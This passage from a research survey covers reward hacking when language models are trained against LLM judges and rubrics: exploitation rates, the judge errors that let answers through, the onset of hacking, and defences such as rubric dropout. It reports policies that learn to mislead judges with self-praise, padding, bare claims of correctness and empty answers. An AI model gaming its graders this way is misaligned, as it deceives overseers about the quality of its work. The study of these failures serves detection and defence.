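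To measure exploitation, they looked only at what the policy had just learned. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test questions. The exploitation rate is:

$$E=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge accepts criterion $k$ now but rejected it 25 steps earlier, $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and $w_k$ is its weight. The sums cover every criterion of every test question. If the judge newly accepts ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects six of them, the rate is 60%. A criterion that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as exploited, which makes the measure conservative.

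With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

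The exploitation rate can rise even when the judge makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts four new criteria in every interval, while the number it rightly accepts falls from six to two because real progress is slowing. The rate then rises from 40% to 67%. The scores are easier to interpret than the rate. In medicine with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps and then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. By the panel's standard, training against a weak judge improved the answers at first.

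HealthBench scores show a similar turning point. The original model scored 21.4. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3 after 200 steps and fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 at step 350 and scored 31.6 at step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

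### What the judges let through

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge accepted a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. They sorted these into three types of error.

In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave credit to an answer that met only part of the criterion. For example, a rubric might ask for three warning signs, and the judge might accept an answer that gives only two. In 34.6%, the judge accepted something the answer only implied, such as a reason for avoiding a drug when the answer just said to avoid it. In the other 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. For example, one criterion in the data requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and a judge might accept a general remark about blood changes instead.

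GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that rubric checking in general has these weaknesses. That may be right, but language models also explained and sorted the errors, which could have made the two judges look more alike than they are.

These errors come from rubrics that are mostly about facts. In the medical rubrics the researchers analysed, criteria for style and communication carry only 11.3% of the weight. A criterion such as "Has a tone that suits a beginner" doesn't list separate items, so a judge can't overlook a missing one. Judges of conversational style may therefore fail in other ways.

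### Detecting the turning point without a panel

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a second measure, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. A policy that has fully learned a rubric's criteria should write much the same answer with or without the rubric.

To test this, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each question. They then compute how probable the policy finds each answer $y$ without the rubric and with it:

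$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{without}}(y)-\ell_{\text{with}}(y)\big]$$

The symbol $\ell$ stands for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. A value of −0.3 means that a typical token is about 26% less probable when the rubric is hidden. The value rises towards zero as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Both measures improve during most of a run, which inflates the correlations, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's own score kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no reason to stop earlier.

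Seeing the rubric helps the model a great deal, which gives the measure a good target. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Reinforcement learning with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

But the gap only measures progress towards answers that satisfy the rubric. If the rubric leaves out something important, the gap can keep closing while the answers get worse.

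### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still reward a poor answer, because the rubric may omit something that matters. Researchers look for judge errors by having a different judge score answers with the same rubric, and for omissions in the rubric by having the original judge score them without it.

Mahmoud and colleagues did the latter with the policy that had trained on medical questions with gpt-oss-120b. The panel compared its answers with the original model's on 500 questions. When the panel members used the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. These are their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7:

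| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The rubrics encouraged longer answers, since 90.2% of their weight was on things an answer should contain and only 8.6% on errors or unwanted content. Listing ten facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could ramble or mislead.

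During training, the answers went from meeting 27.6% of the "should contain" criteria to meeting 42.5%, but their success on criteria against errors and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. They improved most on criteria asking for a safety disclaimer, from 25.6% to 60.4%. An extra disclaimer earns credit, and little in these rubrics penalizes the added length. This explanation is plausible but rests on correlations, because the researchers did not train a policy on more balanced rubrics.

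The comparison without a rubric was also not neutral about length. The judges had instructions to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. When answers to the same question met more of the "should contain" criteria, they tended to include more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. Part of the drop in the correctness rating may therefore be another effect of length. A reader who wanted thorough coverage might rate the longer answers higher than these judges did.

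The effect was milder on HealthBench questions, where the same policy's answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters and the overall rating without rubrics fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. A better judge reduced the loss of quality in both fields. In science, the overall rating fell by 1.65 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. But even in the best case, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons on overall quality.

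### Judges that reason before they score

The Scale AI study's strong judge was clearly more accurate than its weak one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that judges with almost equal accuracy can also lead to opposite results. Their study, from Meta and Yale, used general requests from the Tülu 3 data, so it is closer to ordinary chat.

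The reference, gpt-oss-120b, rated answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of these ratings. Non-reasoning judges learned to write the score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference's written reasoning, then were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores. Some reasoning judges skipped the imitation stage.

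Each judge then supplied the reward for training small policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The table shows how closely the judges agreed with the reference on a fixed set of answers (100 is perfect agreement) and how the reference scored the resulting policies.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as training continued |
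| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| Qwen3-4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| Qwen3-8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning without imitation | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |

The agreement scores of the two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than one point, but only training with the judge that had imitated the reference produced policies that the reference rated highly. Training with the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics did not, even though that judge had the highest agreement of all. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the decline, but neither size nor a KL penalty prevented it.

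A judge's agreement on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to whether a policy will exploit it in training, because the set may not include the kinds of answers that later fool the judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, also found this on mathematics problems. From the same starting policies, training led to exploitation of a 97.9% accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems, but of a 93.3% accurate judge in only one of three. Across their main set of runs, accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance.

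The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter and longer versions of the reference's reasoning. The judge that wrote 43 tokens on average had an agreement of 79.9, and policies trained with it showed more severe reward hacking than those trained with a judge that wrote 200. The judge that wrote 982 tokens produced the best results by the reference's standard.

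#### High scores from a misled reference

Policies trained with reasoning judges got high scores from the reference judge, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to write text that misled it into scoring answers highly even when they didn't do what the user had asked. They inspected 100 answers from one policy and found the same strategy throughout. The reference judge's instructions already warned against such attempts, and strengthening them several times did not help.

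The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with another model's. A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. Another version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower.

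Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference's reasoning is essential for training an effective judge. That is true if "effective" means that the policy trained with the judge gets high scores from the reference. A less favourable explanation for those scores is that the judge learned the reference's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so answers that got undeserved high scores from the judge also got them from the reference. Policies trained with judges that had not imitated this reasoning learned tricks that did not get high scores from the reference, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

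In the Scale AI results, the exploitation rate stayed flat with gpt-oss-120b as the strong training judge, but this finding suggests that a flat rate early on doesn't rule out a later failure. The medical runs in that study ended before step 500. In the Meta and Yale experiments, scores from the reference rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then jumped, probably because the policies had learned a strategy that worked. Steps in the two studies aren't equivalent, since the data and batch sizes differ.

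### What can a reference made of models establish?

An imperfect reference judge can still reveal a problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues that when the scores of the training judge and a stronger reference judge move apart during training, a fixed bias in either one can't be the cause. If the reference judge scores every answer 0.1 too high, it does so both at the start and at the end, so the bias doesn't affect how much the gap changes.

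This holds for a constant error, but many biases depend on features that training changes. Suppose both judges add 0.05 for every extra 100 words. If training makes the answers 300 words longer, both scores rise by 0.15 and the gap between them doesn't change. A widening gap is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but two scores rising together are much weaker evidence that nothing is. In an extreme example, the Meta and Yale policies scored near the top of the scale with both judges, though their answers were useless.

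Using several models as the reference helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel of $n$ is worth from the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between the judges' errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 on pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test of judges. The three models are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, even though they come from different companies and were each right 91 to 93% of the time. Errors by frontier judges and small open-weight judges were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. A panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, but its majority verdict was slightly less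 accurate than that of the three frontier models (91.5% against 93.3%).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss when nine judges from seven model families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Neither study used the panel from Scale AI, but both suggest caution about the 95 to 97% agreement among its members. Some disagreement doesn't prove that judges are independent, either. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics*, two judges disagreed on about 12% of items, which the paper treats as a sign that they score independently, but they could still make many of the same errors on the other 88%.

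A judge can also share errors with the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it themselves. The paper recommends checking each combination of judge and model against questions with known answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues did check their judges against people. Medical and science experts labelled about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or unmet, and the researchers scored each judge by macro-F1:

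| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |

The labels confirm that GPT-4o-mini is the weaker judge, though by a smaller margin than in the comparison with the panel. They give little reason to trust the panel's members over gpt-oss-120b. When gpt-oss-120b accepts a criterion and the panel rejects it, the panel may be wrong, so the 15 to 28% exploitation rate under the strong judge is uncertain.

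The experts labelled answers from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy optimised against a judge. They also assessed single criteria and never chose between the original model's answers and the trained policy's. So there is no human evidence for or against the panel's preference for the original model when the panel had no rubric.

### What people preferred

A small human comparison shows that training with judges can produce answers people like better. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on writing, instruction following and decision support. The reward combined a rubric score, an overall rating and, where the prompt allowed it, program checks. Three people then compared 150 pairs of answers without knowing which came from the trained policy, and four language models did the same:

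| Majority verdict | Trained policy better | Tie | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% |
| Language models | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |

People saw more ties than the models did, but when they had a preference, they favoured the trained policy about as often (85% against 83%). The overall rating in the reward may have helped by covering qualities missing from the rubric, though this comparison didn't test that. The original model was also weak at these tasks, so it had a lot of room for real improvement. The three people were not experts, and they could have missed a plausible factual error more easily than a badly organised paragraph. Answers that people prefer overall can also be worse in specific ways. Experts preferred Goel and colleagues' research plans overall but rated them as less feasible.

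People need to rate only some of the answers. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a way to calculate how many human ratings a study needs when language models supply the rest. It allows models to replace human raters when little is at stake and the quality being rated is well defined, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for matters such as safety and mental health.

Human ratings don't always provide a single right answer either. Evaluators commonly merge several people's ratings into one "correct" label and choose the judge that matches it best. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) finds that when a criterion is ambiguous or people have good reasons to disagree, this can select a judge that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by other methods. People are especially likely to disagree about style. In the comparison of 150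 pairs, one person called 34% of them ties and another called 47% ties.

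## Can exploitation of a judge be predicted or detected early?

A reference panel reveals exploitation only after the policy has changed. A team would rather know before training which weakness the policy will exploit, or at least notice the behaviour while it is still rare. Researchers can test whether a warning came early only if they know when exploitation began. The planted biases of Wang and colleagues provide this starting point, which ordinary training lacks.

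### Dating the start of exploitation

In their test environment, CHERRL (June 2026), the reward is the ordinary judge's score plus the planted bonus:

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b,\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer has the rewarded feature and 0 if not, and Qwen3.5-27B judges both parts. The log records the reward with and without the bonus, and the average gap between the two shows the share of answers that earned it. A gap of 0.1 means 20% of answers earned the bonus. Wang and colleagues count hacking as starting at the first step where this gap passes a threshold and the feature is also common among the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

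| Rewarded feature and task | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases, health | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Particular words, health | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Particular words, instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Fixed structure, instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise, health | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

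No hacking appeared in the other two runs, which rewarded blessing phrases on instruction-following tasks and a fixed structure on health questions.

All six hacked models did worse in their own field than a model trained without the bonus. On IFBench, training without a bonus raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3. The models rewarded for words or structure scored 27.3, and the one rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7. On HealthBench, the bonuses for words and blessing phrases lowered the score less than the one for self-praise and removed only part of the improvement from training.

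A general chat benchmark could have missed this self-praise. On Arena-Hard, the model that learned it on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, and the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge has some of the preferences that the policy learned to satisfy.

### Why some biases take hold sooner

Wang and colleagues call the ease with which a policy finds a bias its *discoverability*, and the speed at which the behaviour then spreads its *exploitability*. They link discoverability to whether the feature tends to appear in good answers, meaning those with a clean score above 0.5. The odds ratio in the table measures this over the first 60 steps, before any hacking:

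$$\text{OR}=\frac{P(b=1\mid\text{good})\,/\,P(b=0\mid\text{good})}{P(b=1\mid\text{not good})\,/\,P(b=0\mid\text{not good})}$$

If 20% of good answers and 30% of the others contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, for an odds ratio of 0.58. Rewarding quality then discourages self-praise, and the bonus has to outweigh that effect. With a ratio near or above 1, rewarding quality has little effect on the feature or reinforces it.

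The three runs in which hacking began earliest also had the three highest odds ratios. But there were only six runs, and the repeat runs with other bonus sizes fit the explanation poorly. With a bonus of 0.3, the structure on instruction-following tasks had a higher odds ratio than the words on health questions (0.88 against 0.79), yet hacking began at step 316 for the structure and step 133 for the words. The order was also reversed with a bonus of 1.0. An odds ratio also ignores how common a feature is. Self-praise, for example, may have taken hold late because the model rarely praised its own answers at first.

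After the onset, the rewarded behaviour increased by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one with the fixed structure. Wang and colleagues think this structure was hard for a small model to write. When they asked the original policy, Qwen3-4B, to produce each feature, it succeeded in 100% of attempts for the words, 98.7% for blessing phrases and 95% for self-praise, but 66% for the structure.

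A larger bonus made the structure start spreading earlier but did not make it spread faster. Its share among top-scoring answers took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can cancel the size of a reward.

### Predicting which flaw comes first

Lyu and colleagues (November 2026) base their prediction on how often the policy produces a pattern. Their judges compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, and some accept answers that contain no mathematics at all. The researchers studied 14 such patterns, including a lone symbol, an opening phrase with nothing after it, and a bare assertion that the answer is right. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it, so they multiply the two rates:

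$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}$$

The number of answers per training step, $N$, is 256. The propensity $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded answers with the pattern per step at the start of training.

In one run, 2.13% of the starting policy's answers claimed authority in place of a solution, and the judge accepted 61% of them. Another 0.59% said that the answer was provably correct without proving it, and the judge accepted 90% of those. The exposures are 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 and 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4. The policy exploited the first pattern, which had the higher exposure but the lower false-positive rate. Exploitation was predicted to begin at step 82, with a 90% window from 44 to 153, and it began at step 60.

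Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, showed any of these patterns, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the amounts rotated across three versions of the policy, so a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

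Of the 36 main runs, 24 combined four judges with hard and easy problems and the three versions of the policy, nine tested three further judges on hard problems, and three had no planted patterns. Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12. It had the highest false-positive rate in six and the highest propensity in two. In five runs it had neither.

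The false-positive rate is more useful for predicting which patterns a policy will exploit at all, though exposure is slightly more accurate. In the 24 runs, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97.4% of comparisons, and a higher false-positive rate in 93.7%. A team that can test only the judge would therefore still learn a lot from its false-positive rates about which patterns a policy will exploit.

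These rates also explain why the judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited more often than the one with 93.3%. The more accurate judge accepted two of the empty patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the other accepted them on 13% and 37%. Newer judges can have this weakness too. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone symbol on 84.7% of problems but almost never accepted the other patterns, whereas Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems.

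Lyu and colleagues recorded further predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs with only two planted patterns, and in three of four runs where a program rejected one pattern. Blocking the pattern exploited first in an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, and the policy then exploited another. But exposure doesn't predict much about what happens later. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300, because the judge accepted it more often.

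### Why hard prompts matter

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The explanation lies in how GRPO calculates advantages. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets

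$$A=\sqrt{\frac{7\,(1-q)}{8\,q}}$$

(The 7 and 8 appear because the code uses the sample standard deviation.) If the judge accepts only an empty answer, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47. If the judge accepts seven of the eight answers, each accepted answer gets 0.35. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and almost two thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit got about 2.6 times as large an advantage on the hard problems.

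Empty answers also have a larger advantage on the hard problems because the judge accepts fewer of the other answers. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time is far above average when the judge accepts a fifth of all answers, but slightly below average when it accepts two thirds. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference.

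### Would this work for style?

The evidence for exposure comes from one small policy, 300 training steps and problems with whole-number answers. Unlike the patterns in that evidence, bold text and compliments already appear in many of a chat model's answers, so the model doesn't need to discover them by chance. A judge of style also tends to give a slightly higher score rather than a wrong pass, so there is no false-positive rate to measure.

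Covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together, can handle both cases. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that one training step changes the average level $T$ of any feature $s$ of the answers by

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s),\qquad \omega=\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\omega$ is the factor by which the step changed an answer's probability. The formula is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A feature spreads if the answers that training reinforces tend to have it, whether or not the reward targets it. Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic questions that included a suggested answer, and rewarded only correctness. The covariance closely tracked changes in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model. But the formula can only explain a change,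 not predict it, because $\omega$ is known only after the step.

To get a forecast, one can use the reward in place of $\omega$. Suppose a feature appears in a share $p$ of the answers to a prompt, the judge's bias adds $b$ to their scores, and those answers are otherwise better by $d$ on average. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r,s)=p\,(1-p)\,(b+d)$$

If headings appear in half of the answers and earn an extra 0.05, and self-praise appears in 1% and earns an extra 0.3, with $d=0$ for both, the covariances are 0.0125 and 0.003. Headings would initially get about four times the push, although the judge's bias towards them is only a sixth as large. For a rare feature, the formula is close to $p\times b$, which resembles exposure. A negative $d$ corresponds to an odds ratio below 1. This extrapolates from results on mathematics and arithmetic, and neither Lyu and colleagues nor Soubki and colleagues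 tested it on a judge's style preferences.

Even a good estimate of how often a policy hacks at the start of training may not predict when hacking will become common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems with loopholes in the tests. A policy that hacked more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point where half of its answers were hacks. Sampling more answers per prompt could make a policy reach that point sooner, and starting with easy problems also seemed to. These findings are compatible with the exposure results, because those compare patterns within one run, while *SimHack* compares different ways of training.

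They also built a simulator of how hacking spreads between prompts and fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. For eight new training recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model, the simulator's prediction of the median onset of hacking was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each recipe. Four prompt orders chosen with the simulator nearly doubled the time to onset compared with four standard ones. The method needs earlier runs on the same set of prompts and a hack detector, which is much harder to write for conversation than for code.

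### Attacking a rubric before training

A strong model can search for unanticipated flaws, which counting known patterns can't reveal, as *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) showed in September. Each of its 169 tasks consists of some documents and a question that the documents can't settle, so an honest answer has to say that they can't.

First, a language model writes a rubric from the documents and the question. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest one against the rubric. Opus 5 then checks its own answer against a written list of claims that the documents do and don't support. The rubric fails the test if a dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one.

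One task required a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents COVID-19 infection, but the documents reported no trials of this. One rubric criterion gave full credit for "0.0%", even though a lack of trials doesn't prove that the drug has no effect. The attack gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Rubrics from eleven models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, and on 36% to 98% of 45 tasks selected because earlier rubrics had failed on them. Rubrics written from the list of supported claims never failed on those 45, though the same list also defined what counted as dishonest. A generic rubric that rewarded decisive answers failed on 64%, and rubrics from seven of the eleven models did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can guide the attacker. Asking for rubrics that reward faithfulness to the evidence lowered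 the failure rate for Claude Sonnet 5 from 67% to 49%. The drops for two other models were smaller and less certain.

The failure rates are unreliable because they depend on which model checks for dishonesty. With the same rubrics, attacks and scores, three different checking models gave failure rates of 33%, 76% and 67%. The test is therefore better for finding bad rubrics than for estimating how common they are. It should be run on the exact rubrics that will supply the reward, because drafts by the same model vary. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six drafts for each of 45 tasks, 27 of the tasks had some drafts that failed and some that didn't.

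An attacker that reads the rubric tests it more harshly than a policy that only receives scores. In a small trial without an attacker, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric. For the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the top-scoring answer was always honest. But choosing the best of five answers optimizes against the judge far less than hundreds of training steps would. The tasks also concerned evidence rather than style. For a style rubric, a team could ask the attacker for a bloated or flattering answer that meets every criterion.

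### Noticing exploitation during a run

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches a training log for the point where hacking begins. It can read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores at each step, but not the clean score or the bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed, counts how often the suspected feature appears at several steps, and then searches around the point where the count starts to rise. The team compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simple monitor that read three answers at each of 16 steps without comparing the steps.

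| Detector | Total error over six runs | Runs missed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 steps | 0 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 steps | 0 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 steps | 0 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 steps | 0 | $1.56 |
| Simple monitor | 217 steps (three runs) | 3 | $0.003 |

The specialised agent's estimate of the onset of exploitation was off by 4 to 16 steps in five runs and by 82 steps in the sixth, the run with the fixed structure. The change in that run was so gradual that the reference date is uncertain. An exploratory version with a different model inspected little besides the first and last steps of a run and dated the onset to step 631 instead of 116. People who read only the latest answers could make the same mistake.

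These results come from finished runs, so the agent could look at late answers, where the behaviour was obvious, and then search for its first traces. This is impossible during training, when the late answers don't exist yet. All six runs contained hacking, so the test could not measure the rate of false alarms.

A team could question the policy during training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models against incomplete tests. At successive checkpoints, they showed the model a solution and asked whether it was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without being correct. The models got better at answering these questions before hacking became frequent, and checkpoints that answered well but showed little hacking went on to hack often. A chat team could ask each checkpoint which of two answers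 the judge would prefer and why, although a model may know what a judge prefers without tailoring its answers to those preferences.

Searching the policy's reasoning for stated intentions works less well early on. In EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, the reasoning contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in 35 of 56 exploits at an early checkpoint, but in only 32 of 192 at a later one. EleutherAI also tried to estimate the rate of rare exploits by starting the model's reasoning with text that leads to them, then correcting for how improbable that text was. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 in a billion, while the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. The trend in the estimates separated models that later exploited the tests from those that didn't. But EleutherAI calls the result inconclusive, because the experiment used fine-tuning on exploits in place of reinforcement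 learning, which made the models easy to tell apart.

### What a team could measure

Before a training run, a team can sample several answers to each of a few hundred prompts from the starting policy and score them with the actual judge and rubrics. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 answers, about 5% of the number in one of their training runs. The team can measure how much answers to the same prompt vary in length, headings, bold text, compliments and claims about their own quality. For each feature, it can also measure how much higher answers with more of it score. Scoring a few dozen empty or off-topic answers would test whether the judge rejects them.

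A clean sample gives only limited reassurance. A pattern that is absent from 4,000 sampled answers could still occur in 0.075% of the model's answers, which is an exposure of 0.19 at 256 answers per step. The relation that Lyu and colleagues fitted between exposure and onset, if extended far beyond their data, would put the onset of exploitation at about step 1,550. Their runs ended before that step, but a long run could reach it.

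During the run, the team can keep counting the same features and compare the average advantage of answers with and without each one. In the earlier example of the 150-word explanation, the two answers with bullets have an average advantage of −0.69 and the two in prose have +0.69, so that update would make bullets less common. From this calculation, which needs only the training log, the team can tell that compliments are about to become more common, but not whether users would mind.

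To detect exploitation early, the team needs a judge that isn't used in training, along with measures such as the exploitation rate or the self-internalization gap, and people to compare answers from the start, the middle and the latest step of training. If a feature keeps spreading after the outside judge's score has stopped rising, the team can stop the run and return to any checkpoint saved before the spread began.

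## What makes the reward harder to exploit?

Returning to an earlier checkpoint undoes the damage but leaves the weakness in the reward, so the model can learn to exploit it again in the next run. A stronger judge and a length penalty both make the reward harder to exploit. Developers can also change how the rubric, the judge or the training algorithm works.

### Dropping criteria at random

If a rubric criterion such as "is well organised" appears on many prompts and counts at every step, the policy can learn one tidy opening summary that satisfies it everywhere. The method in *Rubric Dropout* makes this reward less reliable. At each step, the code removes a random fraction $f$ of the criteria, keeps at least three, and computes the reward from the rest:

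$$\tilde r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if the code keeps criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise. All answers in a group use the same selection of criteria, because GRPO compares them with each other. The method needs no extra judge calls.

Dropout adds noise to the advantages, especially for answers that are ahead on a single criterion. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 1 point, one on a single criterion and the other on four criteria worth 0.25 each. With $f=0.5$, both leads average 0.5, but the first is always either 0 or 1 (a standard deviation of 0.5), while the second usually stays close to 0.5 (a standard deviation of 0.25). The shortcut therefore earns as much on average as the broader improvement, but less consistently. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

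They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with about 30 criteria each. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, was the reference judge. Every 20 steps, both scored answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table gives the reference judge's scores:

| Policy and field | Best score, no dropout | Steps 400–600, no dropout | Steps 400–600, 30% dropped | Steps 400–600, 50% dropped |
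|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
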